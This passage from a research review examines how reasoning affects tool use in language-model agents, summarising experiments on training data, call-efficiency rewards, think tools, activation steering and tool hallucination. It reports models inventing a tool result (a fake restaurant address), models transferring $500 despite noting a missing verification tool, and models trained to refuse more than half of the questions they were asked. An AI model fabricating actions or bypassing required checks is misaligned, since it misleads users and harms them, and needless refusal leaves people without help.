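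| Examples for fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Full High set | 66.24 |
| A quarter of the tokens, chosen at random | 66.67 |
| A quarter, random but matched on source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.39 |
| A quarter, most reasoning per call | 69.75 |
| A quarter, most reasoning in total | 65.15 |
| Half the tokens, most reasoning per call | 67.92 |
| The same half, with the middle of the pre-call reasoning removed | 65.85 |

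Selecting examples by reasoning per call beats using the full High set by 3.51 points. Repeating a smaller random set accounts for 0.43 of these points, and matching the mix of examples accounts for another 1.72. That leaves 1.36 points, or about 87 questions, for pre-call reasoning itself. This remainder could be luck, because Hu and colleagues report only one run of the matched random selection, and scores for the full High set had a standard deviation of 1.08 points across three random seeds. The advantage over the full High set is more secure because it appeared with all three seeds, though it averaged only 2.11 points.

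Choosing trajectories by their total reasoning fails, probably because it favours those with many calls. A trajectory with six calls and 20 tokens of reasoning before each has more reasoning in total (120 tokens) than one with two calls and 50 tokens before each (100 tokens), but it explains each call less.

Removing the middle of the reasoning is a more direct test, because the questions, calls, results and answers stay the same. Hu and colleagues kept only the opening sentences and the last sentence before each call, which left about half the tokens, and trained for twice as many passes to make up the difference. Accuracy fell by 2.07 points. A shortened example might include the decision to enlarge a chart's axis, for example, but not the explanation of why its units matter. But the cuts also made the reasoning incoherent, and the extra passes meant the model saw every call and answer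 twice as often. A fairer test of length would have used complete but concise reasoning.

Does better pre-call reasoning teach a model when to call a tool, or how to use one? The evidence is stronger for how. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, judge samples of tool use on two of the benchmarks, MathVista and WeMath:

| Judged after reinforcement learning | MathVista, full set | MathVista, selected set | WeMath, full set | WeMath, selected set |
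|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first call was justified | 62.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| The tool and its arguments were appropriate | 21.5% | 35.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| The model used the result of its code correctly | 41.9% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 84.2% |

The model trained on the selected examples writes better calls and uses the results better on both benchmarks. It is also better at deciding whether to call a tool on WeMath, but worse on MathVista. Most of the first-call percentages are consistent with samples of only 32 attempts, so either difference could be partly chance.

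With tools enabled, that model's accuracy rises by 1.18 points, while the model trained on the full High set loses 2.66. However, tool calls can't explain all of the gain. On ChartQA, the model gains one point, or 25 questions, but calls a tool on only 15 questions, or 0.6% of the benchmark, so at least 10 of the extra correct answers came without a call.

All the controls use one 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Hu and colleagues repeated only the main comparison on another model, Qwen3.5-4B, where the selected examples raised accuracy from 72.67% to 74.35%. Length is also only a proxy for quality, since a short passage that states exactly what is missing may be better than a long, rambling one.

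### Why many calls helped in ASTER

In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wanted to prevent what they call interaction collapse, in which a model reasons at length by itself and runs code only to check the answer. They had GPT-OSS-20B solve mathematics problems with Python and kept 45,000 trajectories with correct answers and no failed calls. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on different subsets of these and trained each version with the same reinforcement learning.

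The 4,000 examples with at least nine calls led to the highest accuracy on AIME 2025, followed by the full collection, the 37,000 examples with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the 4,000 examples scored 54.6%, below the original model's 72.7% without tools, but it reached 85.0% after the full course of reinforcement learning.

The two papers disagree less about accuracy than about whether tool use survives. PRIOR's final scores were close, with the High model 1.4 points behind. But its many-call examples led the model to abandon tools, while ASTER's led to sustained use. Several differences could explain this:

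| | PRIOR | ASTER |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Not specially trained to reason | Already a reasoning model |
| Tasks | Images, charts and some mathematics | Competition mathematics |
| Many-call examples | At least four calls, about 930 tokens written by the model on average | At least nine calls, with a context of up to 32,000 tokens |
| Examples without tools in the many-call set | A quarter | None |
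| Most calls per rollout | 8 | 50 |

Hu and colleagues favour an explanation based on the reasoning before each call. Their High examples had to fit several calls into a short text, while ASTER's had room for many calls and long reasoning. The explanation is plausible, but ASTER doesn't report how much reasoning came before each call.

The equation for I suggests two more explanations. First, Python can do calculations in competition problems that a model often gets wrong by hand, so C may overtake D once the model learns to use it. Enlarging a chart that the model can already read helps much less. Second, ASTER's many-call examples never show the model answering without a tool, so the initial value of I is probably close to 1. At I = 0.99, the factor I(1 − I) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at I = 0.5. So even if calls hurt at first, reinforcement learning would push the model away from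 them only slowly, which would give it time to get better at using them.

ASTER's comparison also has a weakness, because its training sets differ in size as well as in the number of calls. Several passes through 37,000 examples change a model far more than the same number through 4,000, and TRICE found that too much imitation can harm later reinforcement learning. Neither paper varies the number of calls and the reasoning per call independently on the same tasks, which would be necessary to separate their effects.

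The best number of calls also depends on how many the model is allowed at test time. In another ASTER experiment, when 256 calls were allowed, a model trained with up to 50 scored 83.0% and one trained with up to 10 scored 77.7%. When only two were allowed, the first model scored 32.3% and the second 51.5%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) found that fewer, more deliberate calls worked better than frequent ones. But when ASTER used that project's examples for fine-tuning, the model settled at about four calls per problem and did no better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

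### Rewarding restraint

Some developers discourage harmless but useless calls by rewarding models for making fewer. Yang and colleagues had a judge model decide whether each call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The effect of their misleading tag disappeared, and accuracy on the arithmetic problems did not fall.

A fixed price per call can backfire. If a right answer earns 1 and each call costs 0.25, a right answer after four calls earns the same as a wrong answer with none. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, avoid this by calculating two separate advantages. One compares all the rollouts on accuracy. The other compares only the correct rollouts with one another, using a reward of 1/(T + 1) for T calls. Suppose that two of four rollouts are correct, one with no calls and one with three. Leaving aside a small reward for format, the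 calculation is:

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Economy advantage | Total, with economy weighted at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +1 | +1 | +1.15 |
| Right, three calls | +1 | −1 | +0.85 |
| Wrong, no calls | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, two calls | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Wrong answers earn no reward for efficiency. Few rollouts are correct early in training, so accuracy dominates at first, and efficiency matters more as the model improves. Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with ordinary GRPO to 2% with this method, while accuracy rose on all five benchmarks they compared. On V\* Bench, which tests finding small details in images, the score rose from 88.7 to 91.1, a difference of only about five of its 191 questions. With a weight of 0.20, it fell to 87.4. The very low rate of tool use also suggests that these benchmarks seldom needed the tools.

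These methods still depend on the model sometimes trying to answer without a tool. AutoCoA fine-tunes on pairs of examples that compare answering with and without a tool. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang et al., 2026) builds this comparison into reinforcement learning by disabling tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts. It also penalizes extra calls less on hard questions. With the paper's settings, a correct rollout with two more calls than necessary keeps 35% of its reward if 12 of the 16 rollouts are correct, but 78% if only four are. Models trained this way made 18% to 25% fewer calls on average than models trained with GRPO, and their average scores were 7% to 10% higher in relative terms.

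Training a model to make fewer calls can also lead it to stop calling tools almost entirely. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC-PO, an earlier method that compares each rollout with the correct rollout that used the fewest calls. As the model made fewer calls, that minimum kept falling, and after 300 updates the model averaged 0.01 calls per rollout.

CARE-PO instead fixes a budget for each task before training, based on the shortest chain of necessary steps a judge model can find in a successful example. If the model gathers all the evidence on a task with a budget of three, a correct answer earns 1.16 with two calls, 1 with three and 0.62 with six. With a budget of ten, going three calls over reduces the reward only to 0.85. Missing evidence also counts toward the budget, so a correct answer with no calls earns 1, the same as one that uses the whole budget.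 CARE-PO also adds the successful example to each group of attempts, so the group still has a tool-using attempt for comparison if the model stops calling tools.

CARE-PO trains the model to respond to a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort. At low effort, the 27-billion-parameter model made 5.2 calls per GAIA question instead of 10.7, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. Similar training cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls from 8.3 to 3.4 with almost no change in success. More than half of the smaller model's reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, almost all of which had failed. But the judge considered 21% of the calls eliminated in the smaller model necessary. On 2Wiki, where most questions need just two pieces of information, the smaller model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

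## Does reasoning between calls improve tool use?

To use tools well, a model has to make the right number of calls, write each one correctly, and make sense of the results. Reasoning between calls might help with the last two. But tools are useful even to a model that writes no reasoning, so a test of the reasoning has to give the same tools to the versions with and without it.

### What tools add by themselves

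*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gives two reasons why tools help regardless of what a model writes between calls. A tool can do things that producing text cannot, such as looking up a record or changing a file. It can also provide a lot of information for few tokens. A program that tests every whole number up to a million might take 40 tokens to write, while doing the same checks in text would take millions. Some problems therefore can't be solved within a fixed token limit without the tool. Unit tests and proof checkers also save tokens, because the model can drop a wrong answer after reading a line or two of output.

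*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,100 smart-home tasks, allows a rough separation of the two benefits, because its developers tested one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without each. In the tool version, the model starts with a list of rooms and devices. It has to query devices for their current state and then control them, one call at a time. In the one-shot version, the prompt describes the whole home and the model writes all its commands at once. The developers ran both versions with DeepSeek's thinking mode on and off. Weighting each category by its number of tasks gives these success rates:

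| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 51.2 | 69.5 | 18.3 |
| Tool calls | 67.7 | 75.0 | 7.3 |
| Gain from tool calls | 16.5 | 5.5 | |

Tools and thinking partly substitute for each other. Suppose a user wants to turn on every kitchen light that is off. In the one-shot version, the model has to find those lights in a description that can cover 135 devices. With tools, it can request the kitchen lights and get a short list. A tool can also reject a badly written command and let the model try again. In the one-shot version, wrong argument names made up 18% of DeepSeek's classified errors even with thinking on.

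The 7.3-point gain includes the effect of reasoning before the first call, because switching thinking off removes that reasoning too. The model may do most of its planning at that stage. To isolate the effect of reasoning between calls, an experiment would need a version of the model that reasons only before the first call, and few experiments include one.

### Where thinking helps in a smart home

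When DeepSeek had tools, thinking raised its success rate most on tasks that depend on a user's stored preferences (15 points), questions about the state of the home (12) and requests that build on earlier conversation (9). It helped least with scheduling (3) and requests that involve several devices (4). In a preference task, the user might say only "Time to sleep", and the model has to connect this with the humidity level and sleep mode the user likes at night.

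The size of the home mattered too, but in opposite directions in the two versions:

| Home | Gain from thinking, no tools | Gain from thinking, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Medium | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Complex | 21.8 | 0.9 |

Thinking helps more as the home gets more complicated when the model has no tools, but with tools the gain almost disappears. One possible reason is the limit on calls, since better reasoning can't complete a request in a large home if it takes more calls than the limit allows. In a task with a limit of ten, an agent used six calls to inspect devices one by one, adjusted a single light and never got to the air conditioning or the music. Making too many calls accounted for 29% of DeepSeek's errors with tools and thinking.

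The results for multi-device requests in complex homes fit this explanation. DeepSeek completed 14% of them with tools and thinking, 16% with tools alone, and 32% in a single answer with thinking. It could evidently work out more of these tasks than it could finish through tool calls. However, *SMH-Bench* doesn't report how many calls each mode made, so thinking may also have caused more unnecessary queries.

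Some of the results come from too few tasks to interpret. On scheduling in complex homes, DeepSeek succeeded 50% of the time without thinking and 40% with it, but that is a difference of only three tasks out of 30. Overall, models with tools did better with thinking in 14 of the 21 combinations of category and home size, compared with 20 of 21 for models without tools.

### Short and long reasoning in mathematics

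The gains are larger in DeepTool, which trains small models to use Python. He and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on trajectories with thinking and another on trajectories without it. Thinking raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark from 31.6 to 43.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 32.6 to 46.4 for Qwen3-4B. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 15.0 to 38.3 on AIME 2024 but gained only 1.7 points on GPQA, the science benchmark.

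The version "without thinking" still writes a short analysis before each program, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. The two versions also trained with different length limits, 7,000 tokens for the one without thinking and 15,000 for the other.

The pizza problem mentioned earlier shows how the longer reasoning can help. In it, a third of a pizza plus 3½ cups of orange slices weighs the same as three-quarters of the pizza plus half a cup of slices, and a cup of slices weighs a quarter of a pound. If P is the weight of the pizza in pounds, the equation is P/3 + 7/8 = 3P/4 + 1/8, and P is 9/5. The thinking model set up this equation before writing any code. The other model treated half a cup as half a pound, so it had 1/2 where it needed 1/8. It solved that equation correctly and got 9/10. It then checked the answer in Python using the same wrong equation, found that both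 sides equalled 47/40, and accepted it.

In this example, the decisive reasoning came before the first call. Reasoning between calls helped the thinking model fix its misspelled "import", but the other model also recovered from an error, after its program tried to turn the letter "p" into a fraction. The example therefore supports more reasoning generally, rather than interleaving specifically.

He and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could use for thinking at each step. Accuracy rose with the token limit and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very low limit, the model could do worse than the version without thinking. He and colleagues attribute this to shallow or truncated reasoning. A model trained on complete reasoning has also had little practice acting on truncated reasoning, so the result doesn't mean that short reasoning is itself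 harmful.

Efficiency here means the accuracy gained over the version without thinking for every 1,000 tokens the model writes. A 20-point gain from a model that writes 8,000 tokens per problem would score 2.5. Efficiency peaked at a moderate budget and then declined. At some budgets the thinking model was more accurate and used fewer tokens in total than the version without thinking, so its advantage there can't come from writing more.

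### A tool that does nothing

A cleaner test is to add a place to reason and change nothing else. Anthropic's "think" tool comes close to this. Willison (2025) points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing. According to the description the model receives, calling the tool will get no new information and will only "append the thought to the log". Any benefit must come from the text the model writes or from the instructions that accompany the tool.

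Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the customer-service tasks of tau-bench, with and without a "think" tool that gives the model a place to write out its reasoning between calls. On the retail tasks, adding the tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, the rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% with both the tool and a prompt containing examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The tool alone produced a smaller gain on the airline tasks. Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool, so the examples might have helped on their own.

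The experiment also offers a rare comparison of reasoning at the start with reasoning between calls. Claude 3.7 did its extended thinking before it began its response, while the think tool let it pause later to consider what other tools had returned. On the airline tasks, the think tool without the special prompt did about as well as extended thinking. On the retail tasks, the think tool did best. These results slightly favour reasoning between calls, at least for a model that could not yet resume extended thinking after each tool result. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the think tool in most cases.

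Anthropic found a smaller but better-measured gain on SWE-bench, where the think tool improved performance by 1.6% on average. The comparison used 30 runs with the tool and 144 without, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool did not help with single calls, parallel calls, or simple instructions. In those cases, the model has either no intermediate result to think about or few rules to check.

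Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a think tool by removing it from a system that solves grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The system used DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking turned off. Five copies of the model looked for patterns and wrote notes, and five more read the notes and wrote programs to carry out the rule. When the program writers had no think tool, the share of puzzles solved within two guesses fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop of 23 puzzles out of 400 (95% interval 2.5 to 9 percentage points).

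The drop may understate the value of reasoning, because the pattern finders kept their own think tools, and the program writers could still explain themselves in a field of the tool that submitted their code. But Moghe and Chin had picked this configuration after comparing 45 on the same 400 puzzles, which may have slightly inflated its original score. Removing the think tool also cut the cost per puzzle by 32%. Moghe and Chin acknowledge they can't tell whether the tool helped by giving the model more tokens to work with or by keeping its reasoning separate from its output.

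Two of their other experiments concern how the model uses results. In the first, the model could no longer revise a program after seeing which example grids it got wrong. This lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could easily be chance. In the second, the model could respond to a failure by sending new copies of itself to look for different patterns. This raised the score by 9.75 points, at about two and a half times the cost. Of the 40 puzzles that only this version solved, 30 involved such a new search. Small corrections to a program did little when the underlying idea was wrong, so feedback was more valuable when the model could use it to look for a different pattern.

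### Rearranging ReAct's thoughts

ReAct was the first prominent paper to claim that reasoning between actions helps. In a simulated household game, its best prompt succeeded on 71% of tasks with thoughts and 45% with the thoughts deleted. The gap was far smaller on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, where the scores were 27.4% with thoughts and 25.7% without.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tests what the thoughts contribute by changing the household examples in several ways. One version moves all the thoughts to the beginning of each example. Another replaces them with a placebo, a stock prompt-engineering phrase unrelated to the task. A third includes two actions that fail, without guidance on what to do next. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

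| Model | Original ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 |
| Claude-Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 |

For the three OpenAI models, moving the thoughts to the start raised scores by 17 to 20 points, and the placebo did about as well as the real thoughts or better. The paper concludes that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance.

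Claude-Opus doesn't fit that conclusion. It scored highest with the original prompt but lost nearly half its score with the placebo. The percentages for GPT-4 and Claude-Opus are all consistent with samples of only 30 tasks. If so, Claude-Opus would have dropped from 17 successes to 9 and GPT-4 would have risen from 7 to 11, and neither change is conclusive. If content mattered only to the strongest model in the test, it might matter more to the much stronger models that came later, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

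The household game may also suit a plan made at the start. To move a thought to the start, the researchers had to remove details that the agent would learn only later, so "Now I find a spraybottle (2)" became advice about what to do once it finds one. That advice stays useful throughout the task because the main uncertainty is which cupboard holds the bottle. In the Finnish film question, by contrast, the model cannot plan the exact wording of its second search until the first returns a list of titles.

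These experiments also test prompts rather than trained models. They change the examples a model imitates, while the model still writes its own thoughts. The results weaken ReAct's original evidence, but they don't show how a model behaves after reinforcement learning has rewarded it for using its reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning before an action

A more direct test is to change the reasoning a trained model has just written and see whether its next action changes. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse of two actions in the same household game, then had models choose between them. Over 400 choices, the original model chose the worse action 81.75% of the time and the right one 2.25% of the time. After training in judging actions, it chose the worse action 28.25% of the time and the right one 50.75% of the time.

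The original model clearly depended on the text in its context, and the trained model depended on it less, which was an improvement in this case. Resistance to edits doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because a model that ignores a bad argument may have checked it against the rest of its context. It would also be wrong to conclude that a model's own reasoning improves its choices just because the model follows an edit.

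Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where the model has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at nearly 100,000 points and forced it to choose one of four moves. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When they replaced the reasoning with a passage from a different decision and interrupted it late, the forced move followed the transplanted passage 68.9% of the time.

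The reasoning also seems to have made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs about its position. Okcu and colleagues estimated those beliefs from the model's internal activations and inferred the value it assigned to each square from its moves. They then calculated how much value a move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimates of the model's position became less precise. But the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, so the calculation is rough at best.

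In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B seem to decide much earlier whether to call a tool at all. Given one case that would end in a call and one that would not, a simple classifier could tell which was which over 90% of the time, before either model had written any reasoning. Its initial prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases.

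To test whether this early signal affects the decision, they averaged the activations for cases with a call (μ₊) and cases without one (μ₋). They then pushed the model's activations h along the difference:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play music. With a positive α, it notes the same problem, reasons that the user probably wants the tool anyway, and sets the volume to 100. With the strongest push, 62 of 100 decisions not to call a tool changed when Qwen3-4B was thinking, compared with 29 when thinking was off. The reasoning often justified the altered decision instead of correcting it.

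The classifier may be detecting whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, which could predict the decision before the model has made it. Esakkiraja and colleagues also applied the push while the model was writing, so a model that thinks for longer receives more of it. That could explain why thinking made the model easier to steer. The two studies can both be right about their own tasks, since deciding whether a listed tool fits the request may need little reasoning, while finding a route through a grid needs more.

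Studies of robots and other physical agents also conflict. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) changed "grasp" to "release" in the reasoning of a robot policy. The edit moved the gripper's approach by an average of 0.1 mm, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and changed fewer actions than replacing the reasoning with gibberish did. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) swapped "left" and "right" in a model's reasoning, and the model's decisions changed to follow the altered conclusion. The results may differ because the second model writes its decision as text directly after the reasoning, while the first produces movements that may depend more on the camera image. Tool calls resemble the second case, since the model writes the call in the same stream as the reasoning.

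Gibberish is a useful control because disrupting the format can change behaviour too. *Why2Speak* (2026) illustrates this with models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting off their reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Restoring the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had some influence, though less than the effect of the cut alone would suggest.

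None of these experiments edits the reasoning between two tool calls. For the Finnish film question, a researcher could do this after the first search returns its list of titles, by replacing the thought that a documentary is a film with one that points to the street in Manhattan, and then record whether the second query changes. The test would also need two controls, one that substitutes neutral text of the same length and one that rewords the original thought. To show whether the reasoning helps, the researcher would also have to compare how often each version answers correctly.

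### Prompts, seeds and extra tokens

Small gains in these experiments can be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that changing the random seed shifted scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks by up to about 3 points. This happens because one different choice early in a task can change the steps that follow.

If the seed shifts a score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points. Gaps of up to about 4 points can then easily arise by chance. Averaging three runs on each side reduces that range to about 2.4 points. The think tool's 2.9-point gain on retail tasks would therefore need several runs to be convincing. Seed variation would be very unlikely to explain DeepTool's 12-point average gain, although the cause of that gain might still be uncertain.

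Changing the prompt can affect results more than changing the random seed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding a few instructions improved Qwen3-4B at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does. When a new way of reasoning is tested with new instructions, as in Anthropic's airline test, the instructions may account for most of the gain.

Extra tokens are harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that reasons between calls does more computation before each one, and neutral text might provide some of the same benefit. Moghe and Chin could not exclude this possibility. The settings in which He and colleagues' models used fewer tokens are evidence against it. So is Claude-Opus's poor result with placebo thoughts, though those thoughts may also have been much shorter than the originals.

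Removing reasoning can also give a model unfamiliar input. This problem affects the retention experiments. PRIOR's shortened training examples have a related problem, because the model had to learn from incoherent thoughts. *SMH-Bench*'s comparison is fairer in this respect because DeepSeek-V3.2 supports a non-thinking mode.

### Which tasks gain most

The table lists the main comparisons, with all scores as percentages. The last column gives scores for the version with more reasoning, reasoning between actions, or meaningful thoughts.

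| What differs | Model | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Smart home, with tools | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| Short or long reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics and science, with Python | 31.6 | 43.8 |
| Think tool | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Retail customer service | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Think tool and special prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Airline customer service | 37.0 | 57.0 |
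| Think tool for program writers | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking off | Grid puzzles | 51.75 | 57.50 |
| Thoughts in the examples | PaLM-540B | Household game | 45 | 71 |
| Thoughts at the start or between actions | GPT-4 | Household game | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Thoughts at the start or between actions | Claude-Opus | Household game | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Placebo or real thoughts | Claude-Opus | Household game | 30.0 | 56.6 |

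More reasoning usually helps a model use tools. The gains are largest when the model has to work out something that no tool provides, such as the right equation for a word problem or which of an airline's rules applies to a request. They are smaller when a tool returns nearly everything the model needs, as in ReAct's Wikipedia questions. The number of calls predicts the gains less reliably. Anthropic recommends reasoning for long chains of calls, but DeepSeek gained almost nothing from reasoning in the largest smart homes, where a call limit may have prevented it from finishing.

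Evidence conflicts on whether reasoning helps with single tool calls. Anthropic saw no benefit from its think tool on such calls, but Tool-N1's score on single-turn tasks fell by about 3 points when its developers stopped requiring the model to reason in the right tags before a call. Claude could already handle simple calls well without the think tool, while Tool-N1's much smaller model was trained with that reasoning and may have learned to choose better arguments by doing it.

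The evidence is weakest on whether reasoning should come between calls. Only two of these experiments compare reasoning between actions with reasoning at the start. In the household game, three older models did better when they reasoned at the start, and one did slightly worse. In customer service, Claude 3.7 did about equally well either way on airline tasks and somewhat better with the think tool on retail tasks. Neither experiment involved a model trained to resume its reasoning after every result. To measure what that training adds, researchers would have to train a second model on the same tasks and let it reason only before its first call.

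## Errors and costs that reasoning adds

A model planning a task may reach a step for which it has no tool and call a tool anyway. Researchers call this tool hallucination, which covers calls to tools that don't exist and calls to real tools that don't fit the task. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025, revised April 2026), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes this error more common.

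The two tests cover 296 tools, with one request per tool in each test. In the first, the user asks for the tool by name, but the prompt lists no tools. In the second, the request needs the tool without naming it, and the prompt lists only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the correct response is that the tool is unavailable. One model instead reported that it had looked up a restaurant and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses and also counted a direct answer as a hallucination, because the tested model could not have obtained the answer without the tool.

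Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each require several tools. Both hallucination rates climbed along with the reward:

| Model | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
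| Trained to think, then call | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The second and third rows differ only in the thinking step, so Yin and colleagues link the increase to reasoning rather than to reinforcement learning in general. But training raised the reward by 0.23 with thinking and by only 0.06 without it. The model without thinking barely learned to use tools, so it had little chance to learn to overuse them. A fairer comparison would use an earlier checkpoint of the thinking model, when its reward was also 0.28.

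Two other results don't have this problem. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools, also raised both rates. So did switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B, which leaves the weights unchanged. Its rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, or about four more requests out of 296. The reasoning version hallucinated more in all eight pairs of models compared, but most of the increases were far smaller than the jump to 90%.

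SynTool itself may explain much of that jump. Every SynTool task comes with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool can help and declining to call one never does. The equation from the PRIOR experiments implies that training would then push the model towards calling a tool every time.

The training didn't simply make the model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning disturbs how the network represents tool requests. After the GSM8K training, the model's internal activations had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics. But after the SynTool training, they had changed about equally on both, so the explanation doesn't obviously apply there.

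The last row of the first table comes from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Here, the better response called the tool if it was present and otherwise admitted that it was missing. The training removed about 60% of the increase in both rates and about half the gain in reward. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but they tested only two remedies, on one model.

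### Training a model to decline

None of this shows what happens when declining can earn a reward during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses the trade-off as one with no known resolution, but doesn't repeat the experiment. The closest evidence comes from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained search agents by reinforcement learning with different shares of unanswerable questions:

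| Unanswerable questions in training | Accuracy (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 0.5 | 47.4 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 6.0 | 51.0 |
| 20% | 42.5 | 29.3 | 57.8 |
| 30% | 30.5 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

A model can evidently learn to decline. When the share was 10%, it did so without losing accuracy, but at 30% it refused more than half the questions. Declining to answer is a different decision from declining to call a tool, although the same trade-off appears once the share gets large.

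Hallucinated tool calls can also become less frequent during reinforcement learning. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that their rate fell from about 8% after supervised fine-tuning to under 1% after GRPO. Its prompt lists every valid tool at each step, and calling an unknown tool returns an error that lists the valid ones. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples show a model recovering from such an error. The figures don't show how much of the drop came from these measures and how much from reinforcement learning. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) also checks calls against the list of registered tools. This check catches invented names but not the wrong choice of a registered tool, such as a calculator for a weather question.

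Several newer models decline well when a tool is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one category, the second version lacks a tool it needs, and a model scores only if it completes the first version and declines the second. The average for this category was 67%, with GPT-4o lowest at 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 96.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined the second version every time they had completed the first. A model can therefore reason well and still decline when a tool is missing, although these results don't show what training produced this behavior.

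Of the eight categories, missing tools was the easiest and conflicting evidence was the hardest, with an average of 28%. When the reason to stop came up only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. In one simulated case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a verification tool was missing and then transferred $500 anyway.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models recognize when code needs no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that needed no fix. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the prompt made a larger difference.

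Remedies may also work only for the tools used to develop them. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. This raised the rate at which four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool from 3.9%–8.6% to 19.6%–31.4%. On two smaller models, five existing remedies cut errors by an average of 8.0 points on the original tools but raised them by an average of about 2.7 points on each of five altered versions (13.5 points when summed). None of the remedies lowered the overall average. Yin and colleagues tested their preference training on a single benchmark, so it could have the same weakness.

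### Thinking instead of looking

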